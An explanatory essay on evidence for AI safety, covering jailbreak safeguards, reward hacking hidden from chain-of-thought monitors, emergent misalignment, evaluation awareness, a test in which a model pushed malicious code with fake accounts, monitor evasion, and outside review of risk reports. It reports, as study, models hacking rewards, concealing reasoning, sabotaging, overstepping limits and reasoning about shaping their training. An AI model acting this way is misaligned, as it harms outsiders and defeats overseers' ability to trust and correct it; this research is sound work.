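Anthropic made Fable harder to jailbreak partly by blocking requests that it knew were probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin. If the classifiers also block requests that only resemble dangerous ones, a slightly successful jailbreak may unlock only something harmless. Anthropic says the margin for Fable was much larger than for any earlier model, and that all the jailbreaks reported by June 30 stayed within it or went only slightly beyond it.

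At launch, the safeguards intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Anthropic did not say how many of these involved harmful requests. Blocked users still got an answer from Opus 4.8, a weaker model, so they lost less than they would have from an outright refusal. But the loss was concentrated among people in a few fields. Opus 4.8 handled most questions about biology and chemistry, and much of the work of security professionals, who have to find vulnerabilities before they can fix them.

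The new classifier flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging, though Anthropic gave no figure for the increase. Anthropic lists debugging among the activities its classifiers are not supposed to block. Every model Anthropic tested could write the exploit demonstration in Amazon's report, so blocking it on Fable probably did little to stop attackers, while programmers lost some of the help they were paying for.

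The June order gives developers a reason to accept such trades. A narrow jailbreak can take a company's product off the market for weeks, while blocking a programmer's request only causes annoyance. Anthropic has since loosened one of the limits. According to the system card for the next version, Fable 5.1, the model is now allowed to look for vulnerabilities in source code, which is close to what Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to do. Outsiders had less chance to test the new models before release. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Anthropic declined to let AISI test Mythos 5.1 beforehand.

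## Safety training: which interventions change behavior and which only change the test result

The classifiers around Fable 5 did not change the model itself. Developers also train models directly, rewarding good behavior and penalizing bad, and then report that the models misbehave less often in tests. The rate would fall if training made a model safer, but also if the model learned to hide its misbehavior or to behave well only when it recognizes a test. Researchers can best distinguish these explanations when they know exactly what a training step rewarded and can measure behavior that the step did not target.

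### A penalty that taught a model to mention its shortcuts less

Most leading models write out their reasoning before they answer. Developers read this text, known as the chain of thought, partly to catch reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task as intended. For example, a coding model might write a program that only recognizes the tests and prints the expected answers.

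In October 2026 Google described a training run in which a penalty for reward hacking had accidentally covered the model's written reasoning. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the run as an example of why the company does not penalize what its models write in their reasoning. The run was small and did not contribute to any product.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), reports that words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning during training. But features associated with hacking became 26% more common in its solutions, and the share of its hacks that it did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

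If we treat those features as a count of hacks, we can work out roughly what happened for every 100 hacks at the start:

| | Start of training | End of training | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All hacks | 100 | 126 | 26% more |
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 | 10% fewer |
| Not mentioned | 11 | 46 | About four times as many |

A developer who tracked only the vocabulary would have thought that hacking had fallen by more than half. The vocabulary fell much more than even the number of openly discussed hacks, perhaps because the model discussed them more briefly or in different words.

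The penalty also made the reasoning less useful as evidence. Suppose a model that solves a task honestly never writes about hacking. At the start, a hacking model's reasoning looked clean 11.2% of the time, so clean reasoning had a likelihood ratio of 1/0.112, or about 9, in favor of an honest solution. By the end, a hacking model's reasoning looked clean 36.4% of the time, and the ratio was less than 3.

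Google compared this run with a similar one in which the penalty was no longer based on the model's reasoning. In that second run, the model mentioned hacking at about the same rate throughout training. This is good evidence that the penalty changed what the model wrote, but it is not evidence that the penalty caused the 26% rise in hacking, since models often find more hacks as training goes on.

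Models also leave things out of their reasoning when nobody penalizes them for it. In Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), models learned to pick wrong answers that earned a reward and did so over 99% of the time, but in most test settings they mentioned this less than 2% of the time. Some models may also be better than others at controlling what they write. According to Cheng, Gemini 3.1 Pro still scores higher than any current model on a benchmark of this ability, and nobody knew this when the model came out because the benchmark did not exist yet.

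### Training on chats, misbehavior on the job

Google's penalty changed the measured result but did not stop the hacking. Anthropic researchers found in November 2025 that safety training can also change the behavior itself, but only in situations like the ones it covered (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*).

Researchers gave a model documents describing ways to hack coding tasks, then trained it on real tasks from Anthropic's own training that they knew it could hack. Once the model learned to hack, it also began to misbehave in ways nobody had trained. When working on the code for a safety research project, it tried to sabotage the project in 12% of runs. Researchers call this spread from narrow to broad misconduct emergent misalignment.

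MacDiarmid and colleagues then gave the model ordinary safety training, using human preferences about its answers to chat-like prompts. Afterwards, the model behaved well on chat-like tests but continued to misbehave on agentic tasks, in which a model uses tools and works through many steps. A reviewer who saw only the chat results would have concluded that the training had worked.

Other remedies worked better, including preventing the model from hacking and making the safety training more varied. Another was inoculation prompting, in which the researchers told the model during training that hacking was allowed. The model still hacked in over 99% of cases, but its other misbehavior fell by 75 to 90%. This is probably because a model that breaks rules to earn a reward learns to break rules in general, and a model with permission to hack isn't breaking a rule.

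*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) similarly reports that models trained with inoculation prompts scored about as well on misalignment tests as models that had never learned to hack. The researchers also tried to get this result by training a model on synthetic documents to believe that hacking was compatible with being aligned. The model expressed this belief when asked, even under adversarial prompting and in debate, and viewed its own hacks more favorably. But the belief did not stop the misalignment from spreading. Someone who only asked the model what it believed would have judged the training a success.

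*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) tested inoculation prompting and two other remedies: mixing bad training data with good data, and training on good data afterwards. All three got models to pass the standard tests, but the misbehavior came back when the researchers added a cue that resembled the bad training data.

In one experiment, researchers trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model then showed no sign of misalignment on ordinary questions. But when a user said they were bored on a fishing trip, rather than on a road trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned. In another experiment, the training data mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful chats. The cue for misalignment was an instruction to format the answer as Python code, even though the questions had nothing to do with programming.

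| Model | Share of training data that was insecure code | Misaligned answers, standard test | Misaligned answers, with the cue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 20% | Under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | Under 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20% | Under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | Under 2.1% | 43.3% |

The fish experiment shows how the rule of three can mislead. The researchers sampled 100 answers to each of the standard test's eight questions and found no misaligned answers among the 800. Under the rule, that puts the misalignment rate below about 0.4%. That bound may be right for those eight questions, but changing a few words in one of them produced a rate more than 20 times as high.

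The cue still brought out misaligned answers after the researchers trained models on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, honest chat. MacDiarmid and colleagues had found something similar with chat-based safety training. When the researchers used inoculation prompting, the prompt itself became a cue, as did innocent prompts of a similar form, even some with the opposite meaning.

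Dubiński and colleagues describe their experiments as small and artificial. The remedies reduced misbehavior somewhat when the cue was present, so developers have good reason to keep using them. Inoculation worked better, though it still did not eliminate the problem, when the models learned from their own outputs or from examples that included reasoning, which is closer to how Anthropic uses it.

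### Evaluation awareness and OpenAI's training against covert actions

None of these models needed to detect that it was being tested, but newer models often do, which makes a good test result harder to interpret.

OpenAI ran into this problem in September 2025 in a joint study with Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) describes a scheming AI as one that covertly and strategically pursues goals its developers didn't intend. The joint study, *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025), looked at covert actions, such as withholding or distorting task-relevant information. OpenAI trained two models to read and reason about principles against such actions before acting. The researchers then tested the models on 26 evaluations that differed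 from the training tasks.

| Model | Covert actions before training | Covert actions after training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| o3 | 13% | 0.4% |
| o4-mini | 8.7% | 0.3% |

These are roughly thirtyfold reductions on tests that the models had not trained on. By the standards of the previous experiments, this is strong evidence that the training carried over to new situations. But the models' reasoning often included remarks that they were probably being tested for alignment. The researchers altered that reasoning and found that awareness of a test made covert actions less common and unawareness made them more common. They could not rule out that awareness had caused part of the improvement.

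To see how awareness can distort a result, suppose that a model suspects a test in a fraction *a* of the test runs. The rate of misbehavior that the evaluator measures is

*a* × (rate when it suspects a test) + (1 − *a*) × (rate when it doesn't)

The rate that matters in real use is mostly the second one. Suppose a model misbehaves 10% of the time when it suspects nothing and never when it suspects a test. If it suspects 20% of the runs, the evaluator measures 8%. If training does nothing except raise its suspicion to 95% of the runs, the evaluator measures 0.5%. The measured rate has fallen by a factor of 16, and users are no safer than before. (These numbers are invented.)

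Running an unrepresentative test more times doesn't make it representative. If a model might behave differently when it suspects a test, the evaluator has to make the test more realistic, vary the model's suspicion while holding everything else fixed, or look at the model's behavior in real use. Reading the model's reasoning for signs of suspicion also helps, but a model may suspect a test without writing that down.

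Models may also adjust their behavior because they are being trained. In *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, Højmark and Newman (2026) found that this model occasionally reasoned, unprompted, that its current actions might be reinforced and shape later versions. In their examples, it seemed to be protecting goals it thought its developers shared. A model with worse goals could use the same reasoning to behave well throughout training so that training would not change those goals.

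### Replaying the Mythos 5 incident

In July 2026, one of AISI's cybersecurity tests affected people outside the test. Mythos 5 was supposed to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. Its cybersecurity safeguards were off, and AISI had left it connected to the internet. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and made fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. AISI (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs.

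During the incident, Mythos 5 wrote that the people it was attacking were simulated. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), a study for AISI, tested whether that belief explained the attack. On long tasks, a model periodically replaces its record of past work with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They then either let the model continue, with a simulator in place of the internet, or asked it directly about the situation.

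With about four additions, Mythos 5 more often than not answered that an attack would be out of scope and would harm a real person. But when it carried on with the task, it attacked in every run, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

So Mythos 5 would have scored well for judgment on a questionnaire. Most of the other models AISI tested showed a similar gap between answers and actions, although for some it nearly vanished when the researchers asked whether the maintainer was real instead of whether a real person would be harmed. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that Mythos 5's alignment training may have carried over less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions. That fits what Anthropic found with chat-based training in 2025, but AISI didn't have the details of Mythos 5's training,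 so their explanation remains a guess.

The model's reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated were also poor. When asked directly, it cited a project file of instructions for AI coding tools in 90% of its answers, but many human programmers also have such a file. AISI found 15 kinds of invalid argument, all favoring the conclusion that would let the model finish its task. The researchers call this motivated reasoning. It can mislead a monitor even if nobody has penalized the model's reasoning, because the text presents a harmful action as harmless. Anthropic concluded that its own monitor would probably have missed a similar incident for this reason.

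AISI then built 100 simulated scenarios to see how common such attacks are. In each one, a model worked on a cybersecurity challenge and had the opportunity to attack outsiders.

| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason given when it didn't |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
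| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The last two rows have the same result but probably different implications for safety. Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be wrong or outside its instructions, while GPT-5.5 mostly reasoned that it would not work. A more capable model that reasoned like GPT-5.5 might attack often. OpenAI's later models did attack more, which is consistent with this, but they also differed in other ways.

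Among Anthropic's models, the rate fell from 60% for Mythos 5 to almost zero for its successors. Suspicion of being in an alignment test also appeared much more often in the successors' runs than in Mythos 5's, where it appeared in only 2%. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore say they cannot confidently attribute the improvement to better alignment. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about the cause.

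Suppose that Mythos 5.1 would still attack 60% of the time when it suspected nothing, and would never attack when it suspected a test. By the formula above, it would have to suspect a test in more than 99% of runs to bring its attack rate down to 0.3%. That seems high, so better training probably accounts for some of the drop. But even if Mythos 5.1 suspected a test in only 90% of runs, the result would be compatible with an attack rate of about 3% in the remaining runs, ten times the measured rate.

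The clean result for Opus 5.5 has the same limitation. By the rule of three, no attacks in 300 runs would put the attack rate below 1%, or below 3% if we count only the 100 different scenarios. Both bounds apply only to simulated tests, which the model may recognize as tests.

Awareness can also make a test overstate the danger, because a model that thinks its surroundings are fake may do things it would not do to real people. GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated, so its 32% is hard to interpret. However, Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to take bad behavior seriously even when the model describes the situation as a simulation. Mythos 5 described real people as simulated in July, and OpenAI found that a model suspected a simulation in 0.76% of its real internal traffic. A model that behaves badly whenever it believes nothing is real is dangerous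 if it can easily mistake real situations for simulations.

*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. That is encouraging, but a lower rate of cheating could have the same two explanations as a lower rate of attacks.

### What makes training carry over

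Training seems to carry over better when it resembles the situations in which people will use the model. Chat-based training fixed behavior in chats, while more varied training also helped with agentic tasks. In 2026 OpenAI went further by training a model on realistic scenarios and rewarding traits such as truthfulness and openness to correction. The model's scores improved on a broad range of alignment benchmarks.

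Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, tried to reproduce this with open models, since OpenAI's training data is not public. They succeeded with GPT-OSS-20B, which improved in areas that the training had left out and became harder to corrupt by asking it to play a bad character. The effect was much weaker on two other models. They suspect that their synthetic data was not good enough for those models, or that newer models had less room to improve. The same recipe, with about the same effort, can therefore produce quite different results, so a developer who reports only the recipe gives outsiders little evidence of how well it worked.

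The scenarios don't have to resemble use in every detail, and no developer could cover everything a user might ask for. But nobody knows in advance which differences matter. People might expect a model trained on chats to behave differently with tools, but few would have guessed that asking for an answer in Python format would matter so much.

Keeping the test out of training also helps, but developers can fail to do this in more than one way. In Google's accidental run, a penalty reached the chain of thought by mistake, and the measure became a target, as in Goodhart's law. A developer who uses the chain of thought for monitoring has to keep it out of the reward and check that it stayed out. In AISI's case, newer models could recognize an alignment test without having seen those particular scenarios. When a model can do this, holding back the questions is not enough.

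The most important question may be whether training removes the cause of a behavior or only its visible signs. *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (Engels and Nanda, 2026) gives an example from Google's Gemini. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), a model learns to imitate example answers, which another model, the teacher, often writes. If the trained model resorts to blackmail in a contrived test, deleting the offending examples often works surprisingly badly.

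The researchers traced the blackmail and a tendency to get confused about the date largely to the teacher. For some small sets of prompts, deleting the examples didn't remove the behavior, but having a different teacher answer the same prompts did. They still don't know which features of the remaining data transmit the behavior. A developer could spend months filtering data, document every step, and end up with a model that behaves much as before.

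Google DeepMind found that most of Gemini's safety-relevant properties seem to come from its initial training on text combined with supervised fine-tuning, not from later reinforcement learning. Its researchers warn that this may not hold for other companies' models or future versions of Gemini. If it is true of Gemini now, extra safety work during reinforcement learning may do less than the same work at an earlier stage.

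Some researchers are trying to measure the causes directly. Apollo Research and OpenAI developed a method for detecting reward seekers, which are models that aim to please whatever grades them instead of doing the task. They take versions of a model from different points in its reinforcement learning and use synthetic documents to teach each one that its grader and some other authority, such as the user, want different things. They then test whose wishes each version follows. If later versions side with the grader more often, the model has learned to favor its grader during training, which counting its hacks would not reveal.

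vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, applied the method to Olmo 3, an open model, and did not find the effect. This may simply mean that Olmo's training did not make it a reward seeker, so it is not much evidence against the method. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) takes a more general approach, with a mathematical framework for measuring which pressures during training make a trait more common.

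If these methods work, a developer could explain why a behavior should have disappeared, as well as show that a test no longer finds it. Apollo Research thinks developers need to be able to say with confidence that training did not reward a model's attempts to subvert them, that strong tests find no tendency to make such attempts, that the model never made one while the company was using it internally, and that anyone monitoring its reasoning would have noticed if it had. Google's accidental penalty would weaken the last of these claims even if it had really reduced hacking, because the model would have learned to keep signs of misbehavior out of the text that monitors read.

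## Outside review of a developer's risk report

Since 2025, Anthropic has published reports that combine claims like these into an argument about how likely its models are to cause a catastrophe. No single test could support the conclusion, so the company also draws on monitoring, experience with earlier models and descriptions of its own procedures. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has reviewed several of the reports. It has generally agreed with Anthropic's conclusions but doubted much of the evidence for them.

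### From the pilot to the August 2026 report

The first report, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), covered Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. It estimated a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that misaligned actions would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe.

Anthropic is mainly worried about AI developers and governments relying heavily on a model, for example to write much of their critical code. The model could slip vulnerabilities into the code or manipulate decisions. It might do so because it pursues a dangerous goal, either persistently or only in certain situations, or because it makes a more innocent mistake when the stakes are high.

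The February 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) based its case partly on prior expectations and partly on tests of the model's alignment. The expectations came from experience with earlier models, the incentives that training creates, and the difficulty of deliberately producing coherently or subtly misaligned models. Anthropic's April *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview also covered the monitoring of training. It examined how well the model could reason without showing it, keep secrets, and act carefully and decisively.

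The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers models that existed by July 15. The most capable overall was an internal model, followed closely by Mythos 5. Anthropic raised its rating of the misalignment risk from very low to low, though it thought the evidence could still plausibly support "very low".

Anthropic considered eight ways a model could do serious harm, including sabotaging safety research, hiding back doors in code, poisoning the training data of later models and escaping onto outside computers. It made separate claims about the misalignment it knew of and the misalignment it might have missed:

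| Kind of misalignment | Why Anthropic considers the risk low | Would Anthropic prevent the harm? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Known | The expected harm is low | Likely |
| Unknown and severe, across most situations | It is very unlikely to exist | Somewhat likely |
| Unknown and severe, in particular situations | The expected harm is low | Likely |

Much of this depends on another claim, that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Anthropic uses "covert capabilities" to mean the ability to deliberately undermine its oversight methods. If a model could do that, the absence of visible misconduct would prove little.

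The last column relies heavily on monitoring. Automated monitors check records of how staff use the models, mostly after the fact. Anthropic also blocks some actions outright and reviews changes to its code. It argues that a misaligned model would probably make several harmful attempts, many of them monitored, and that the monitors would catch at least one, allowing staff to respond.

Suppose that monitors watch a share *m* of the attempts and catch a share *c* of those they watch. If the attempts are independent, the chance of catching at least one out of *k* is

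1 − (1 − *m* × *c*)ᵏ

In an invented example, monitors watch 80% of attempts and catch half of those, which gives them a 99.4% chance of catching at least one of ten attempts. If the model makes only one careful attempt, the chance is 40%. Repeated attempts also raise the chance of detection less if the monitor fails for the same reason each time. If a monitor accepts the excuse Mythos 5 gave in AISI's July test, that its targets were simulated, it may well accept it all ten times.

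Anthropic's account of its internal procedures is process evidence, and some of it was unfavorable. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the blogger thezvi, goes through mistakes that the company disclosed, including exposing models' written reasoning to grading pressure, training a model directly on misaligned behavior during a production run, and letting unrestricted agents reach sensitive resources without monitoring. ai.rud.is's *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) also points to an eleven-month classifier gap that Anthropic had not noticed earlier.

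These admissions make the rest of the report more credible, since a less honest company would have left them out, but they also lower confidence in the procedures. The grading mistake may have made the models' reasoning less revealing, as Google's accidental penalty did, which would weaken the other evidence too.

### What METR accepted and what it discounted

METR reviewed the misalignment section in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to the safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment"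 and were not confident that the methods behind it would detect a higher risk.

The risk can be low even if the models are misaligned. A model that is disposed to sabotage safety research but can't do it unnoticed is misaligned but, for now, not very dangerous. So evidence of limited capability is useful even when nobody knows whether a model is aligned. Alignment tests are less useful then, because a misaligned model may recognize them.

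Evidence of limited capability can also be misleading, because a model might deliberately do badly on tests, which researchers call sandbagging. But to hide an ability completely, the model would also have to do badly in training and everyday work. That is harder than behaving well in an alignment test, so METR reasonably gave capability evidence more weight.

METR gave the monitoring less weight because of examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version. After reading them, Jurkovic and colleagues thought the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. If, hypothetically, the examples showed that monitors catch 10% of the attempts they watch instead of 50%, the chance of catching at least one of ten attempts in the earlier calculation would fall from 99.4% to 57%.

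Anthropic may have had good reasons to withhold the examples, since describing what a monitor misses could help someone evade it. But the omission made the monitoring look better than it was, and public readers can learn from METR's review that they should lower their estimate of the monitoring, but not by how much.

METR had tested Anthropic's monitoring more directly earlier in the year. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI that ran from February 16 to March 16. The assessment covered rogue deployment, in which AI agents inside a company operate without its knowledge or control. The companies gave METR access to non-public information and, according to METR, redacted nothing important to its conclusions except where the report notes it.

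Anthropic gave the most unusual access, letting a METR researcher spend weeks working with internal systems and acting as a misbehaving model. METR (2026) says the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But it concluded that current models would find this very hard, because the researcher had planned the attacks in private notes, and monitors that could read those notes would have caught the researcher almost immediately.

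The monitors were weak against a person but probably adequate against the models of the time, because a model usually has to plan in text that monitors can read. They would become less adequate if models learned to plan without writing their plans down, or to write misleading ones. METR's favorable conclusion about monitoring therefore also depended partly on the models' limited capability.

Preparing for an outside review can itself uncover evidence. In July, after scanning about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to outside companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that in August, while gathering material for METR, staff came across another set of transcripts that contained a fourth incident, from January.

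Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents of similar severity. The size of the first search was a poor guide to its quality, because the figure of 141,000 did not show that a relevant set was missing. The second search is much stronger evidence, although it also relied on Claude to review the 9.2 million transcripts that an initial scan had flagged.

### How METR's earlier reviews compare

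METR's reasons for agreeing with Anthropic have varied more than its conclusions:

| METR's review | Anthropic's claim | METR's conclusion | Main reason or reservation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| October 2025 | Sabotage risk from Opus 4 and 4.1 is very low | Agreed | Agreed partly because capabilities were limited |
| March 2026 | Sabotage risk from Opus 4.6 is very low | Agreed | Doubted how sensitive the alignment tests were |
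| May 2026 | Risk of Opus 4.6 automating research is very low | Agreed | Found Anthropic's evidence inadequate and relied on other evidence |
| October 2026 | Misalignment risk from the July models is low | Tended to agree | Relied mainly on limited capabilities |
| November 2026 | Risk of the July models automating research is low | Agreed | Thought the models might have crossed an early warning threshold |

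Anthropic gave METR both the redacted and unredacted drafts of the pilot report, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). In the March review, METR (2026) disagreed with Anthropic mainly about sensitivity, meaning how often the alignment tests would detect real misalignment. METR had measured Opus 4.6's abilities itself and had preliminary results from several unreleased evaluations, so it did not have to rely on Anthropic's tests alone (METR, 2026).

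The May review is the clearest example of METR accepting a conclusion while rejecting the argument for it. Anthropic had surveyed its staff about their use of Opus 4.6 as part of its case that the model could not automate research. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found significant problems with how Anthropic had interpreted the survey. The sample was too small, the questions were not detailed enough, and METR's own research had shown how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such surveys. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

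The reviewers also found a gap in Anthropic's reasoning, which concentrated on full automation even though AI could speed up research enough to be dangerous before it could do the whole job. METR (2026) wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic based on the original report alone. It agreed because of evidence that appeared after the model's release, including its own test results and the lack of any public report that Opus 4.6 had automated a key field.

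The lack of such reports is weak evidence from public use. Anthropic could not have had this evidence when it decided whether to release Opus 4.6, and no developer will have it for a new model on release day. If a developer's argument becomes convincing only after several months of public use, the developer has not justified the release, even if the release turns out well.

METR had much more access for its November review, including access to extensive non-public data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the July models posed a low risk, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold.

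How much METR's five agreements prove depends on whether it would have disagreed if the risk had been high. In October, METR was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk, and it had only Anthropic's report to work from. Readers can learn more from METR's reasons than from the number of times it agreed.

### Why an argument from limited capability expires

METR measures AI progress partly by a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that time horizons on METR's mostly software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. The time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, public models had reached up to 27 hours on a newer and harder set of tasks.

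Anthropic's August report covered models up to July 15, and METR's review of it appeared on October 20. At the measured rate, time horizons would have grown by about 85% between those dates, so the review covered an older generation of models by the time it came out.

Time horizons are only a rough guide to when the argument stops holding, because a model could become better at long programming tasks without becoming better at deceiving its overseers. The abilities that Anthropic examined in April, such as keeping secrets, are more relevant, but proving that a model lacks an ability gets harder as models improve. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic's best task-based tests for automated research had saturated, meaning that the models did too well for the tests to show their limits.

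Capability also affects how much the other evidence is worth. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerously misaligned, and that tests and monitors would detect this with probability *d*. If they never raise false alarms, a clean result has a likelihood ratio of 1/(1 − *d*) in favor of safety. The table uses invented detection rates:

| Chance of detecting misalignment | Likelihood ratio of a clean result | Remaining chance of misalignment |
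| --- | --- | --- |
| 95% | 20 | 0.6% |
| 50% | 2 | 5% |
| 10% | 1.1 | 9% |

If a new model is better at hiding misalignment, a developer could get the same clean results from the same tests but have much less reason to trust them. The new model would probably also do more harm if it were misaligned. Suppose the chance of detection falls from 95% to 50%, and a misaligned model becomes ten times as likely to succeed in causing a catastrophe. With the same test results, the overall risk would then be about 95 times as high.

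Anthropic acknowledges much of this. In its August assessment, it lists as limitations that models may have stronger covert capabilities than it believes and that capabilities could change suddenly with scale. In the pilot, it had limited its conclusion about future models to a specified scope. Readers can use these limits to judge when to stop relying on the argument, but the limits don't provide a replacement for it. Once models are capable enough to do serious harm covertly, Anthropic will need either much better evidence about their goals or safeguards that work even if those goals are bad, and in October METR did not think it had either.

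### Objections to the reviewer and to the reports

Some critics doubt that METR can hold Anthropic to account. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that AI companies give outside evaluators such as METR employee-like access, and compared these evaluators to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) replied that METR lacks independence and staff, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. Gyges cites METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that METR works from a shared research center that hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to recuse itself under the standards for financial auditors.

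METR's willingness to criticize Anthropic's evidence partly answers doubts about its independence. For the October review, Anthropic could veto publication or redact any passage. Jurkovic and colleagues report that it redacted nothing and that none of their conclusions changed. But a company can influence a reviewer without using its veto, since the reviewer knows that the veto exists. The review terms have since improved. The journalist 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* that Anthropic announced on October 15 that six METR staff had begun receiving nearly the same access as its own risk team, and that Anthropic would have no veto over their published risk analysis.

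The new arrangement addresses the veto and should make it harder for Anthropic to hide problems. But it doesn't give METR a bank supervisor's power to order changes, and working alongside Anthropic's staff may strengthen the social ties that worry Gyges. Anthropic also still chooses its reviewer, so it could pick a more lenient one. Audits required by law might limit that choice.

Giving outside reviewers more access has not given the public more evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a serious reason, because publishing research methods could speed up the development that METR is worried about.

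METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk and to say whether they depended on redacted information. It also provided a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. In the pilot, Anthropic (2025) had also asked METR and an internal stress-testing team whether the redactions were appropriate.

These measures help, but the public still can't check whether the evidence supports the conclusion. METR saw evidence about what the models can do, while readers of the redacted assessment know mainly that a competent reviewer examined that evidence and reached a conclusion. Much of the evidence about outcomes therefore reaches them only as evidence about process. This matters more when the evidence is ambiguous, and METR says much of what it saw had several plausible interpretations.

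Another objection is that anyone writing a safety case starts with the conclusion that the system is safe enough, looks for support, and may stop looking for problems once the argument seems complete. The review of the Nimrod crash found that the people who prepared the aircraft's safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway. All eight of Anthropic's main claims about misalignment point toward low risk. Its claim to have considered enough threats is especially open to this mistake, since a threat that nobody thought of leaves no visible gap in the argument. METR found one such omission in February's report, the danger of research speeding up before full automation.

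Anthropic can reply that it raised its rating rather than defending the old one, disclosed embarrassing mistakes, and invited criticism from inside and outside the company. These are good signs. The August report also includes Claude's review of the assessment, but this adds little independence because the assessment is about Claude models.

A reviewer can counter the bias by arguing the opposite, that the model is dangerous, and checking which evidence rules that out. METR's researcher did something similar by attacking the monitors instead of reading a description of them. A developer can also commit in advance to what would change its conclusion. Anthropic had a threshold for automated research but updated it between the February and August reports. METR thinks the July models may have crossed their early warning threshold anyway. The commitment is stronger if someone other than the developer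 decides when a model has crossed the threshold.

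## Laws that require safety procedures, and what is known of their effects

Anthropic chose to publish its risk reports and to let METR review them. Three US states and the European Union now have laws that require some of this work. These laws mostly regulate how a company manages risk and let the company decide how much risk to accept. It is too early to know what they have achieved, since the first of the state laws took effect only in January 2026. The best evidence on what such rules can do comes from older laws on workplace safety and pollution.

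### What the laws require

California's *SB 53* (2025) applies mainly to developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train a frontier model, meaning one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Each developer must publish and follow a frontier AI framework that describes how it decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe, what it does to reduce that risk, and how it weighs both before release. With each new model, it must also summarize its risk assessments and their results. The law defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident in which a model does something such as help make a biological weapon.

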